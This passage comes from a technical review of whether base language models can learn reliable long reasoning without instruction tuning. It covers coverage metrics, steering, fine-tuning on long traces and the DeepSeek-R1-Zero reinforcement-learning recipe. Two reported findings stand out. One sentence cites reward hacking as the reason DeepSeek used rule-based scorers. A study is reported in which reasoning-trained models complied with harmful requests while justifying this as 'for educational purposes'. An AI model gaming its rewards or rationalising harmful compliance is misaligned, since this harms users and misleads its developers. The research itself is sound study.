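The two studies also measured the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues got an accuracy of 34.5%, and Cai and colleagues got 17.7%, but their figures for coverage at $k = 256$ were close, at 96.2% and 94.1%. Test conditions can evidently halve a base model's accuracy while hardly changing its coverage, so a single low accuracy score is poor evidence of a fixed limit.

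### Base and instruct models given the same number of attempts

Comparing a base model with its instruct version shows more directly what instruction tuning changes. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, did this with Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, on GSM8K. The instruct version solved 81.2% of the problems with one sample and only 3.8 points more with five, while the base model gained much more from the extra samples. They conclude that instruction tuning narrows a model's output to particular paths, so further attempts add little.

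The same numbers are also consistent with a model that is reliable on most problems. If the model had an 81.2% chance of solving each problem, five attempts would solve nearly all of them. Coverage reached only 85.0%, so the failures must be concentrated on the same problems. If both figures come from the same five samples, the instruct model was right in about 96% of its attempts on the problems it solved at least once. A reliable model should gain little from extra samples on problems it can solve.

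The two models were also prompted differently, since the base model saw one solved example and the instruct model saw none. The temperature of 0.3 limits variety among samples, especially for a model whose predictions are already confident. Ishibashi and colleagues also tested a third model, which they made by continuing Gemma2-9B's pretraining on ordinary texts, each preceded by a reconstruction of the thinking that might have produced it. With two samples this model passed the instruct model's five-sample score, and with five it reached 91.7%. It had no instruction-tuning stage, but Gemma's instruct version wrote the reconstructed thoughts, so the third model may have learned the instruct model's patterns from them.

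Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models*, ran a larger comparison, with 16 models of between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. All the scores are coverage at $k = 20$. On GSM8K, most of the base models beat their instruct versions when the prompt contained no solved examples:

| | Instruct, no examples | Base, no examples | Instruct, 8 examples | Base, 8 examples |
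|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 61.9% | 56.7% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6% | 98.9% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

The gaps of around 30 points probably come more from how the models were tested than from instruction tuning. Munjal and colleagues tested the base models with CoT decoding, which starts 20 answers from the 20 most likely first tokens and continues each by always choosing the most likely next token. For the instruct models, they drew 20 random samples at a temperature of 0.05. That temperature is so low that many of the samples must have been nearly identical, so the instruct models effectively got close to one attempt instead of 20.

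The two groups also had different output rules. The instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, while the base models could write freely and a small language model extracted their answers. With eight solved examples, the instruct models' scores rose by 19 to 33 points in the cases above, so they clearly could do the arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues left testing both groups with identical sampling to future work.

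The choice of grading program added further noise. Munjal and colleagues report discrepancies of up to 10.8%, a figure that comes from Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, where the base model led the instruct model by 10.8 points under one program and 0.8 points under another. Other results in their paper differ by more. For Qwen3-8B, a 12.4-point lead for the base model disappeared under the second program. Qwen3-14B's instruct version scored 39.8% or 68.1%, depending on the program, on a set of MATH problems altered so that memorised solution methods no longer work.

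They also report that base models do better on MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations. However, the base versions of Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B, two models from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error. Twenty varied attempts also help particularly when the answer is a small whole number, as in many clinical risk scores. Kimi-K2's base version led by 28 points on diagnosis scores but trailed by 11 on laboratory calculations.

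Several base models, given no solved examples to imitate, correctly answered more than 95% of school mathematics problems at least once in 20 attempts. This shows only that the models can reach correct answers. The study doesn't measure how often a single answer from a base or tuned model is right.

Cai and colleagues' starting scores give a fairer comparison, because they tested Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version under the same protocol. On MATH-500, the instruct model was much more accurate (49.8% against 17.7%), with nearly the same coverage at $k = 256$ (95.4% against 94.1%). On AIME 2025, neither model got anything right on single attempts, but the instruct model had higher coverage (53.3% against 26.7%), a difference of only eight problems. For this pair, instruction tuning came with a large gain in accuracy on MATH-500 and no loss of coverage on either benchmark. We can't tell from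 this comparison how much of the improvement came from learning to follow requests and how much from learning more mathematics, since instruction data can contain both.

### What solved examples restore

A few solved examples in the prompt can provide some of the same control without training. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the base version of Gemma-2-9B on 50 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They ran it once with no examples and once with three that showed step-by-step reasoning.

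| | Base, no examples | Base, 3 examples | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 76% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 16% | 70% | 74.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 36% | 57.9% |

The paper's text reports gains of 20 to 54 points, but its figures give 26 to 54. Either way, the gains are large, and because they are gains in accuracy, they are more relevant to reliability than most of the sampling results. Each base score comes from only 50 questions, so its margin of error is about 12 or 13 points. The remaining gaps to the instruct model on GSM8K and MMLU are within that margin, but the gap on BIG-Bench Hard is larger.

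The examples improved the format much less. Jia and Mu wanted answers in at least three separate steps, because in their main experiment they corrupt one step and check whether the model carries the error forward. Without examples, the base model never produced such answers. With three examples, it produced them in 22% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard but still never on GSM8K or MMLU. Jia and Mu therefore dropped the base model from the main experiment.

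Gemma-2-9B could reach many more right answers after seeing three examples, but it still didn't lay out its work as requested. This result separates solving a problem from following a requested format, which people tend to conflate when they say a base model lacks control. It is much better evidence that instruction tuning makes a model easier to use than that a model needs it to reason reliably. It is also weak evidence about long chains of thought, because none of these tasks needs thousands of tokens.

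Solved examples don't always help. In tests by Munjal and colleagues, eight examples raised the coverage of Llama3-3B's base version on GSM8K from 56.7% to 73.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 97.7% to 93.0%. On harder problems, the length of the examples also becomes an issue.

### Why developers score base models by coverage

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, from Yandex, reports that the quality and length of the examples in the prompt could both substantially change a base model's scores on problems that call for long reasoning. On MATH-500, longer worked solutions generally gave better results. For harder problems, Yandex removed the examples, judging that they could hold the model to a particular length of reasoning, and let it reason at any length.

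Removing them brought back the usual problems of base models, malformed answers and large differences between samples. The team therefore drew many answers per problem and reported coverage for most of the hard benchmarks. NVIDIA had also reported coverage for its Nemotron base model, at $k = 32$ on AIME 2024. Coverage is useful to developers deciding whether to train a base model further, because they want to know which problems it can solve at all and expect later training to handle format and consistency.

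Prompting affected the models in different ways. On LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, the Yandex team measured accuracy with one worked example at a temperature of 0, and without examples at a temperature of 1. From the first setting to the second, AliceAI's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 60.4%, while Nemotron's fell from 50.4% to 34.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero without examples in every setting the team tried, and the team left it out of that comparison. With examples, it scored 80.7% on MATH-500 and 38.1% on LiveCodeBench.

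A score near zero may only mean that the model doesn't treat a bare question as something to solve. High coverage is also limited evidence of what pretraining alone can do. The last stage of AliceAI's pretraining used 280 billion tokens to develop reasoning and tool use, and the team says the many-samples protocol is especially informative after that stage. AliceAI had therefore already been trained on a great deal of reasoning when the team tested it. For tasks that involve tools and users, the team fine-tuned every base model on the same data before comparing them, instead of relying on sampling.

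### Steering a base model while it reasons

Instead of sampling repeatedly until a good chain of thought turns up, researchers can try to produce one by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations at chosen moments. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses steering in a three-stage experiment to test whether base models already have the separate skills that reasoning models use.

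The researchers first collected reasoning traces from a model trained to reason and recorded its activations for each sentence. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to sort the sentences into types, such as setting up a calculation or checking an earlier result. They didn't have to choose the types in advance.

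Second, they optimised a vector for each type to make the base model write that kind of sentence. They kept the base model's parameters fixed and adjusted only the vector, so that adding it raised the probability the base model gave to the reasoning model's sentences of that type.

Third, they let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the reasoning model's activations indicated that a step of type $c$ was due, they added the matching vector $v_c$ to the base model's activations $h$:

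$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_c,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The rest of the time, the base model wrote unaided. Steering touched only about 5–12% of tokens.

They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that steering closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

In tests on GSM8K and MATH-500 with three base models and four reasoning models, the best result came from steering 12% of tokens, which recovered 91% of the gap between the base model's score and the reasoning model's. For comparison, if the base model scored 50%, the reasoning model 90% and the steered model 80%, steering would have recovered 75% of the gap.

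This is stronger evidence of ability than a high coverage score. The steered model doesn't get hundreds of tries, so it is much less likely to succeed by luck. The base model also writes most of the tokens, including much of the working. If it couldn't carry out a calculation or check a result, steering it to do so shouldn't help much.

But the experiment doesn't show that the base model is reliable by itself, because a reasoning model decides when each step should happen. Deciding when to check a result or give up on an approach is arguably a large part of reasoning well. The vectors also come from the reasoning model's text, so they may contain information beyond the type of step. The 91% figure is the best case on two benchmarks that are now fairly easy, so it may not hold for problems that need much longer chains.

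The steering vectors induce particular steps within a solution but don't teach the model to follow instructions in general. If inducing those steps is enough to close most of the gap, reasoning training could plausibly directly teach a base model the control it lacks, without general instruction tuning first.

### Blocking a model's preferred tokens

An experiment from August 2026 gives the other side better support. The researchers blocked the tokens a model preferred and measured how many of its correct answers it could still reach. A model with a firmer grasp of the problem should find another way to the answer, while one that depends on a particular wording should fail.

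In the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, but not in Llama, instruct models kept far more of their correct answers than base models did. This measures reliability more directly than coverage does, because it tests how easily a model loses answers it already gets right. It also complicates the idea that instruction tuning merely narrows a model to a few fixed paths, since such a model should lose the most correct answers when its usual path is blocked.

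The Llama result suggests that the benefit depends on what a developer includes in instruction tuning. The test also compares instruct models with base models that have had no further training. These base models may well be more fragile, but researchers would have to give them reasoning training without instruction tuning to find out whether that might make them just as robust as the instruct models.

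## Training base models on long reasoning traces

The simplest way to train a base model to reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's long traces. At least one base model has become reliable this way without a separate instruction-tuning stage, which is evidence that instruction tuning doesn't have to come first. Some models get worse after training on long traces, but this happens to instruct models as well as base models.

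### Comparisons close to a direct test

The best evidence that instruction tuning is necessary would be a study that trained a base model and its instruct version on the same long traces, and found that the base model ended up with lower accuracy but high coverage on hard benchmarks. It is hard to find a published study that reports this pattern and draws that conclusion from it. A few related results do favour starting from a model that has had more training.

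*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B on the same data. The base model improved, but it still scored 10.99% below the released Qwen3-8B, and further below the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The paper concludes that the released model is the better starting point for tasks such as code generation. But Qwen3-8B is already a reasoning model, so its lead could come from earlier reasoning training rather than instruction tuning.

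*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compares distillation into raw base models with distillation into models that first had SFT on the training dataset. The models with prior SFT did better at most data sizes, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. This suggests that prior SFT may reduce the amount of data needed for distillation. The study is weak evidence about instruction tuning for long reasoning, because it concerns distillation in general and the models with prior SFT also had more training overall.

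### Long traces can make instruct models worse

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. All the solutions were correct and at most 16,384 tokens long. The team trained each model on six amounts of data, from 8,000 to 220,000 solutions, and averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500.

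After training on 8,000 traces, accuracy fell across all model families and sizes. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to roughly 6%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, but it passed its original score with 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000. The smallest models never fully recovered. With all 220,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14% before training.

All nine models were instruction-tuned, so a lack of instruction tuning can't explain these drops in performance. If a small base model gets worse after training on a few thousand long traces, the same causes could well be responsible. The study can't show whether instruction tuning makes the drop smaller, because it included no base models.

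Luo and colleagues think the models pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason that way. After only 8,000 traces, the share of the Qwen models' responses that contained reflection, such as rechecking a step, rose from below 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without.

Longer responses leave more room for mistakes. If each step is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of $n$ steps is entirely right with probability

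$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that every step is correct is about 90% for 10 steps and 55% for 60 steps. Checking should catch some of the errors, but only if the checks are sound.

Luo and colleagues tested models on 400 generated arithmetic expressions, each with 5 to 15 operations, to avoid the complications of real mathematics problems. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 8,000 long reasoning traces, its accuracy dropped by 30% and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

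One of their examples shows how checking can fail. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to compute

$$(14 \times 21 \times 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) - 11 + 59 + 71 + 60,$$

which equals 11,440. Before the training, it got this right in a few lines. After 8,000 traces, it wrote more than 5,000 tokens. It added 59 to 11,250, got 11,299 instead of 11,309, and repeated the slip when it went over the sum again, labelling the step "Correct". A second method gave a different total, so the model had a clear sign that something was wrong, but it rejected the second method and answered 11,430. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work repeatedly, and it got the right answer.

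The experiment's design may exaggerate how much the number of traces matters. Luo and colleagues used a batch size of 8 for the smallest dataset and 128 for the two largest, with the same learning rate. Every run therefore had between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, but each update on the smallest dataset, which had 8,000 traces, averaged over only eight traces, which makes training noisier. Some of the recovery could come from larger batches. They also capped responses at 16,384 tokens in testing, so some of the longest chains may have been cut off.

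The early loss also matters for developers who plan to use reinforcement learning afterwards, because training on too few traces first can be worse than training on none, at least for small models. Luo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 instruct models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models first trained on 8,000 long traces stayed less accurate throughout than models with no such training, while those trained on 128,000 improved faster and finished well ahead. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which the traces had initially made worse, ended 13% above the version trained without them.

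### Base models also dip, and then recover

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran a similar experiment on base models. Their main dataset had 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base on it and tested them at several points during training.

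After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved a lot at mathematics, but it had gained little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues then extended training to eight passes, or 640 updates. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, scores first fell, then recovered and usually ended above the base model's. Any dip in mathematics scores was brief.

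Response length did the opposite, rising sharply and then declining. At early checkpoints, the models often wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later responses were shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking. Luo and colleagues saw much the same pattern in instruct models as they added data, which suggests that the dip comes from learning to write long chains, not from the lack of an instruction-tuning stage.

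In these experiments, more of the same training fixed the long, meandering chains and poor scores outside mathematics that the model produced early on. A developer who stopped early could easily mistake these problems for a sign that the base model can't control its reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also trained the models on a second version of the dataset, which kept the problems and final worked solutions but left out the long thinking before each solution. The table gives results from the final checkpoints.

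| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, before training | 14.7% | 77.8% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 66.0% | 95.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Thinking removed | 17.0% | 82.4% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before training | 12.0% | 76.8% | 39.7% | 54.8% |
| Long traces | 47.7% | 90.1% | 48.5% | 56.6% |
| Thinking removed | 13.3% | 77.4% | 45.1% | 63.7% |
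| InternLM2.5-20B-Base, before training | 1.7% | 53.7% | 20.9% | 51.1% |
| Long traces | 16.7% | 80.3% | 41.4% | 46.9% |
| Thinking removed | 5.0% | 57.9% | 35.7% | 52.6% |

The version without the thinking is much like instruction data for mathematics, since it pairs each request with a clear, finished answer. For all three models, it improved instruction following more than the long traces did, but it raised AIME scores by less than four points, while the long traces raised them by 15 to 51 points. So learning to finish and to present an answer properly can't account for most of the gain on hard problems. This comparison doesn't test whether short solutions help as a first stage before long traces.

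The IFEval column gives the usability claim some support. Training on long traces improved instruction following only slightly in the Qwen3 models and reduced it in InternLM2.5. It also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Before this training, Qwen3-14B-Base often answered such requests with a short refusal. Afterward, it tended to begin with warnings, write a justification such as "for educational purposes" and then give the harmful details. A rule-based detector found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training without the thinking and 6.3% before either kind of training. A developer would need to do more work before releasing such a model, even if it reasoned well.

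### How the source of the traces changes the result

Models trained on two sets of reasoning traces can differ greatly in quality even when both sets cover the same problems and reach only correct answers. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected about 500,000 hard mathematics problems. They generated one set of solutions with DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and another with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They then trained four base models on each set separately. The averages below cover five competition benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME and HMMT 2025.

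| | AIME 2025, R1 traces | AIME 2025, gpt-oss traces | Average, R1 traces | Average, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 46.7% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5% | 77.7% | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 18.3% | 41.3% | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 58.9% | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The Qwen2.5-32B result matters most for deciding whether instruction tuning is necessary. Supervised training on long traces took the model from a base checkpoint to 77.7% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs, so the score isn't due to a few lucky runs. This is strong evidence that developers can train reliable long reasoning without instruction tuning first. The traces probably also taught the model to answer requests, as mathematics solutions did in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, but it had no separate instruction-tuning stage beforehand.

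Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to how often the traces branch. They had a language model label each step of a trace as proposing a new approach, deducing something from the current one, verifying or backtracking. In R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% were deductions, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss's traces.

R1 also often proposed several approaches in a row. After one proposal, the chance that the next step was another was 0.53 for R1 and 0.34 for gpt-oss. If each step depends only on the one before it, the average length of a run of proposals is

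$$\frac{1}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is that chance. This gives about 2.1 proposals in a row for R1 and 1.5 for gpt-oss, so R1 more often dropped an idea before working anything out from it.

The students learned the same habit. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than the version trained on gpt-oss's. This can lower accuracy because the student uses up its tokens starting approaches, sometimes returns to one that has already failed, and may never carry the right one through to the end. R1 can branch a lot and still succeed, but a weaker student may be worse at identifying which branch to pursue. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers, so the student was also never trained on cases where R1's branching failed to produce one.

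Running out of tokens only partly explains why students trained on R1's traces score lower than those trained on gpt-oss's. When Li and colleagues raised the response limit from about 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1's traces rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, but the students trained on R1's traces still trailed. Longer training didn't close the gap either.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students. This considerably hurt students trained on gpt-oss's traces, where later steps presumably depend more on earlier ones, but made little difference to those trained on R1's. In the other, they ranked R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its AIME 2025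 score from 54.0% to 59.1%, while training it on the other half lowered the score to 52.3%. Removing the longest 20% of traces made the students worse, so the benefit didn't come from shorter training data.

Branching probably doesn't explain everything. Filtering improved the average scores by at most 3.6 points, and the tests covered only Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, not Llama3.1-8B, where the gap between the two sources was 21 points. Ren and colleagues found that replacing their Qwen3-32B traces with DeepSeek-R1's made only a modest difference. Still, someone who had trained Llama3.1-8B only on R1's traces would have seen 18.3% on AIME 2025 and might have blamed the base checkpoint, even though different traces more than doubled the score.

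### Training a base model on 20 traces

A base model can start to reason at length after fine-tuning on very few examples. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) took 50 competition-level problems from an online mathematics forum and used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, to generate 512 solutions to each. They kept one correct solution per problem, averaging around 3,500 tokens, and fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 20 of these solutions for 50 updates, using all 20 in each update.

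The test had 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the university-run HMMT competitions. Each model answered every problem 64 times. Du and colleagues measured accuracy and the majority-vote score, which counts the most common of the 64 answers as the model's final answer.

| | Accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 20 traces in the prompt | 5.38% | 13.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 20 traces in the prompt | 9.62% | 13.28% |
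| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 11.72% | 16.14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 20 traces | 17.10% | 27.73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 50 traces | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 50 longer traces | 23.30% | 34.77% |

After training on 20 traces, the base model did better than a mathematics-focused instruct model more than twice its size. A model can't learn much new mathematics from 20 solutions, so it must have had most of the ability already. The longer traces in the last row averaged about 6,000 tokens.

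The content of the solutions mattered little. Fifty traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as 50 correct ones (21.21% accuracy). Removing the ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", left accuracy at 18.70%. Du and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the overall structure of the traces. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an instruct model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The trained model was much more sensitive to changes that broke the logical order of the steps than to changes in their content.

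But an accuracy of 17% or 23% is far from reliable. The trained model's majority-vote answer was right on about a third of the problems, even though fewer than a quarter of its single attempts succeeded. The argument that instruction tuning must come first is based on a similar pattern.

More reasoning data seems able to fix the low scores that Du and colleagues found after training on 20 traces. Li and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 500,000 gpt-oss traces, and it scored 77.7% on AIME 2025 and 77.3% on HMMT 2025, two of the competitions in Du and colleagues' test. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues used a stronger teacher and allowed responses twice as long. Even so, the difference is large enough that the lack of instruction tuning is unlikely to explain the low scores.

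### Model size, amount of training and source of traces

Whether long traces help seems to depend a lot on model size. When Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 traces, the 14-billion-parameter model improved across many subjects, and the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics, and kept writing overly long responses. Small base models and small instruct models therefore fail in similar ways. Training on Du and colleagues' handful of traces also didn't work for the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

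Parameter count isn't the whole explanation. InternLM2.5-20B-Base is larger than either of the Qwen3 models in the table above, but it started with much lower scores and reached only 16.7% on AIME 2024. Ren and colleagues also trained the models on long traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These traces contain plenty of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. Training on them raised Qwen3-14B-Base's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%, but InternLM2.5's only from 1.7% to 2.3%. A model probably needs enough knowledge from pretraining before habits such as backtracking help it much.

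A better training recipe can also make a small model much stronger. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 83.3% accuracy on AIME 2025 over 64 responses per question. *MI-Distillation* (2026) notes that small students often gain little from long traces and can do better with short ones, and finds that choosing traces to suit the student improves the results. So there is no fixed size below which long reasoning is impossible, but small models seem to need more carefully chosen training data.

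The amount of training has at least two parts: how many different traces the model sees, and how often it sees each one. Ren and colleagues separated these by training Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates in three ways:

| | Batch size | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 traces, one pass | 32 | 48.0% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 traces, eight passes | 32 | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 traces, eight passes | 256 | 66.0% | 68.9% |

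With the same number of updates and batch size, eight passes through a small dataset beat one pass through a dataset eight times as large. The model seems to need repetition to learn from traces this long, but it can also be overtrained. With 16 passes at a constant high learning rate, performance eventually fell, even in mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

Repetition may also cause harm that appears only in later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions scored 69.9% on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, about the same as a model trained on them once (69.5%). After a short round of instruction tuning, the first model fell to 22.0%, while the second scored 70.8%. A developer who teaches reasoning before instruction following therefore can't tell from the reasoning score alone whether the model will still reason well after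 instruction tuning. New solutions seem safer than repeated ones, since a model trained on new solutions improved from 72.0% to 75.4% after the same instruction tuning.

Training on reasoning traces written by people has worked poorly so far. Du and colleagues asked experienced competition solvers to write out their thinking on the same 50 problems, and revised the instructions three times to get more exploration and a more natural order of discovery. Qwen2.5-32B scored between 3.88% and 5.51% after training on these solutions, compared with 19.29% after training on QwQ's. Du and colleagues suspect that the mix of individual writing styles made it hard to learn from so few examples. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 shorter human solutions of mixed quality, which lowered its scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and IFEval.

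Training on traces from an ordinary instruct model doesn't help much either. Du and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write exploratory solutions and trained the base model on thousands of them, but accuracy stayed between about 11% and 12.4%, even after they had the instruct model add checks and corrections. Evidently, an instruct model can write solutions that sound reflective without giving another model much to learn from.

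## Reinforcement learning directly on base models

A base model that learns from another model's traces may learn to answer requests as well as to reason. Zero RL avoids this because the model learns only from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

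DeepSeek put every training question into the same short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering a user, and it specifies separate pairs of tags for the reasoning and the answer. It contains no worked examples or advice on how to reason. A base model can continue the template as the opening of a transcript, without having learned to follow instructions.

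The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. A program then gave each output an accuracy reward for a right answer (or code that passed its tests) and an equally weighted format reward for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as scorers here because a model in a long training run tends to find outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

DeepSeek turned the rewards into updates with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each output gets an advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group of $G$ outputs:

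$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. In full, it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

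Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the current model gives output $i$, divided by the probability given by the version of the model that generated it. Clipping stops one batch of outputs from changing the model too much. The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

### One group worked by hand

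Suppose each reward is worth one point. Of 16 outputs, two are right and use the tags (2 points each), ten are wrong but use the tags (1 point each), and four are wrong and leave out the tags (0 points). The mean is $14/16 = 0.875$ and the standard deviation is about 0.60. A right answer gets an advantage of $(2 - 0.875)/0.60 \approx 1.88$. The table gives the advantages for this group and three others.

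| Group of 16 outputs | Right, with tags | Wrong, with tags | Wrong, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 10 wrong with tags, 4 wrong without | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| 2 right, 14 wrong with tags | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| 12 wrong with tags, 4 wrong without | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 wrong with tags | – | 0 | – |

The first group trains the model on both format and accuracy, and even slightly reinforces wrong answers that use the tags. In the second group, every output has the tags, so the rewards differ only by accuracy. The third group still trains the model to use the tags, but not to solve the problem. In the last group, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

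A base model must already succeed often enough that some of its groups of attempts contain a right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.156, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer about 93% of the time. That falls to 15% at a probability of 0.01 and 1.6% at 0.001. The model doesn't have to follow instructions in general, and it doesn't have to succeed on every problem from the start, since what it learns from easier problems can raise its chances on harder ones.

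*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this condition on a toy task with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 or 42345. Qu trained three small models on each operation separately until they rarely made mistakes, then gave them problems that mixed the two. None of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each.

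After 150 GRPO updates, two of the three models still had zero accuracy, but Gemma-3-1B had reached 47.6%. Qu found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, so very rare successes can be enough. One of the two models that stayed at zero was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so general instruction tuning had not produced these early successes. After supervised training on 100 task examples with mixed operations, the same model solved 4.6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 31.1%.

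### R1-Zero's result and its defects

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million outputs in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. During training, the responses grew longer and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the answer and the formatting tags. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length to about 65,000 tokens, so some of the final score came from allowing longer responses.

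These figures don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from better control of the output. V3-Base may have lost many points at the start by failing to finish or to present its answers properly. This hardly affects whether instruction tuning is necessary, because even if much of the gain came from control, the model learned that control through reinforcement learning without instruction tuning.

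However, DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and that the model was weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

### Ten smaller base models

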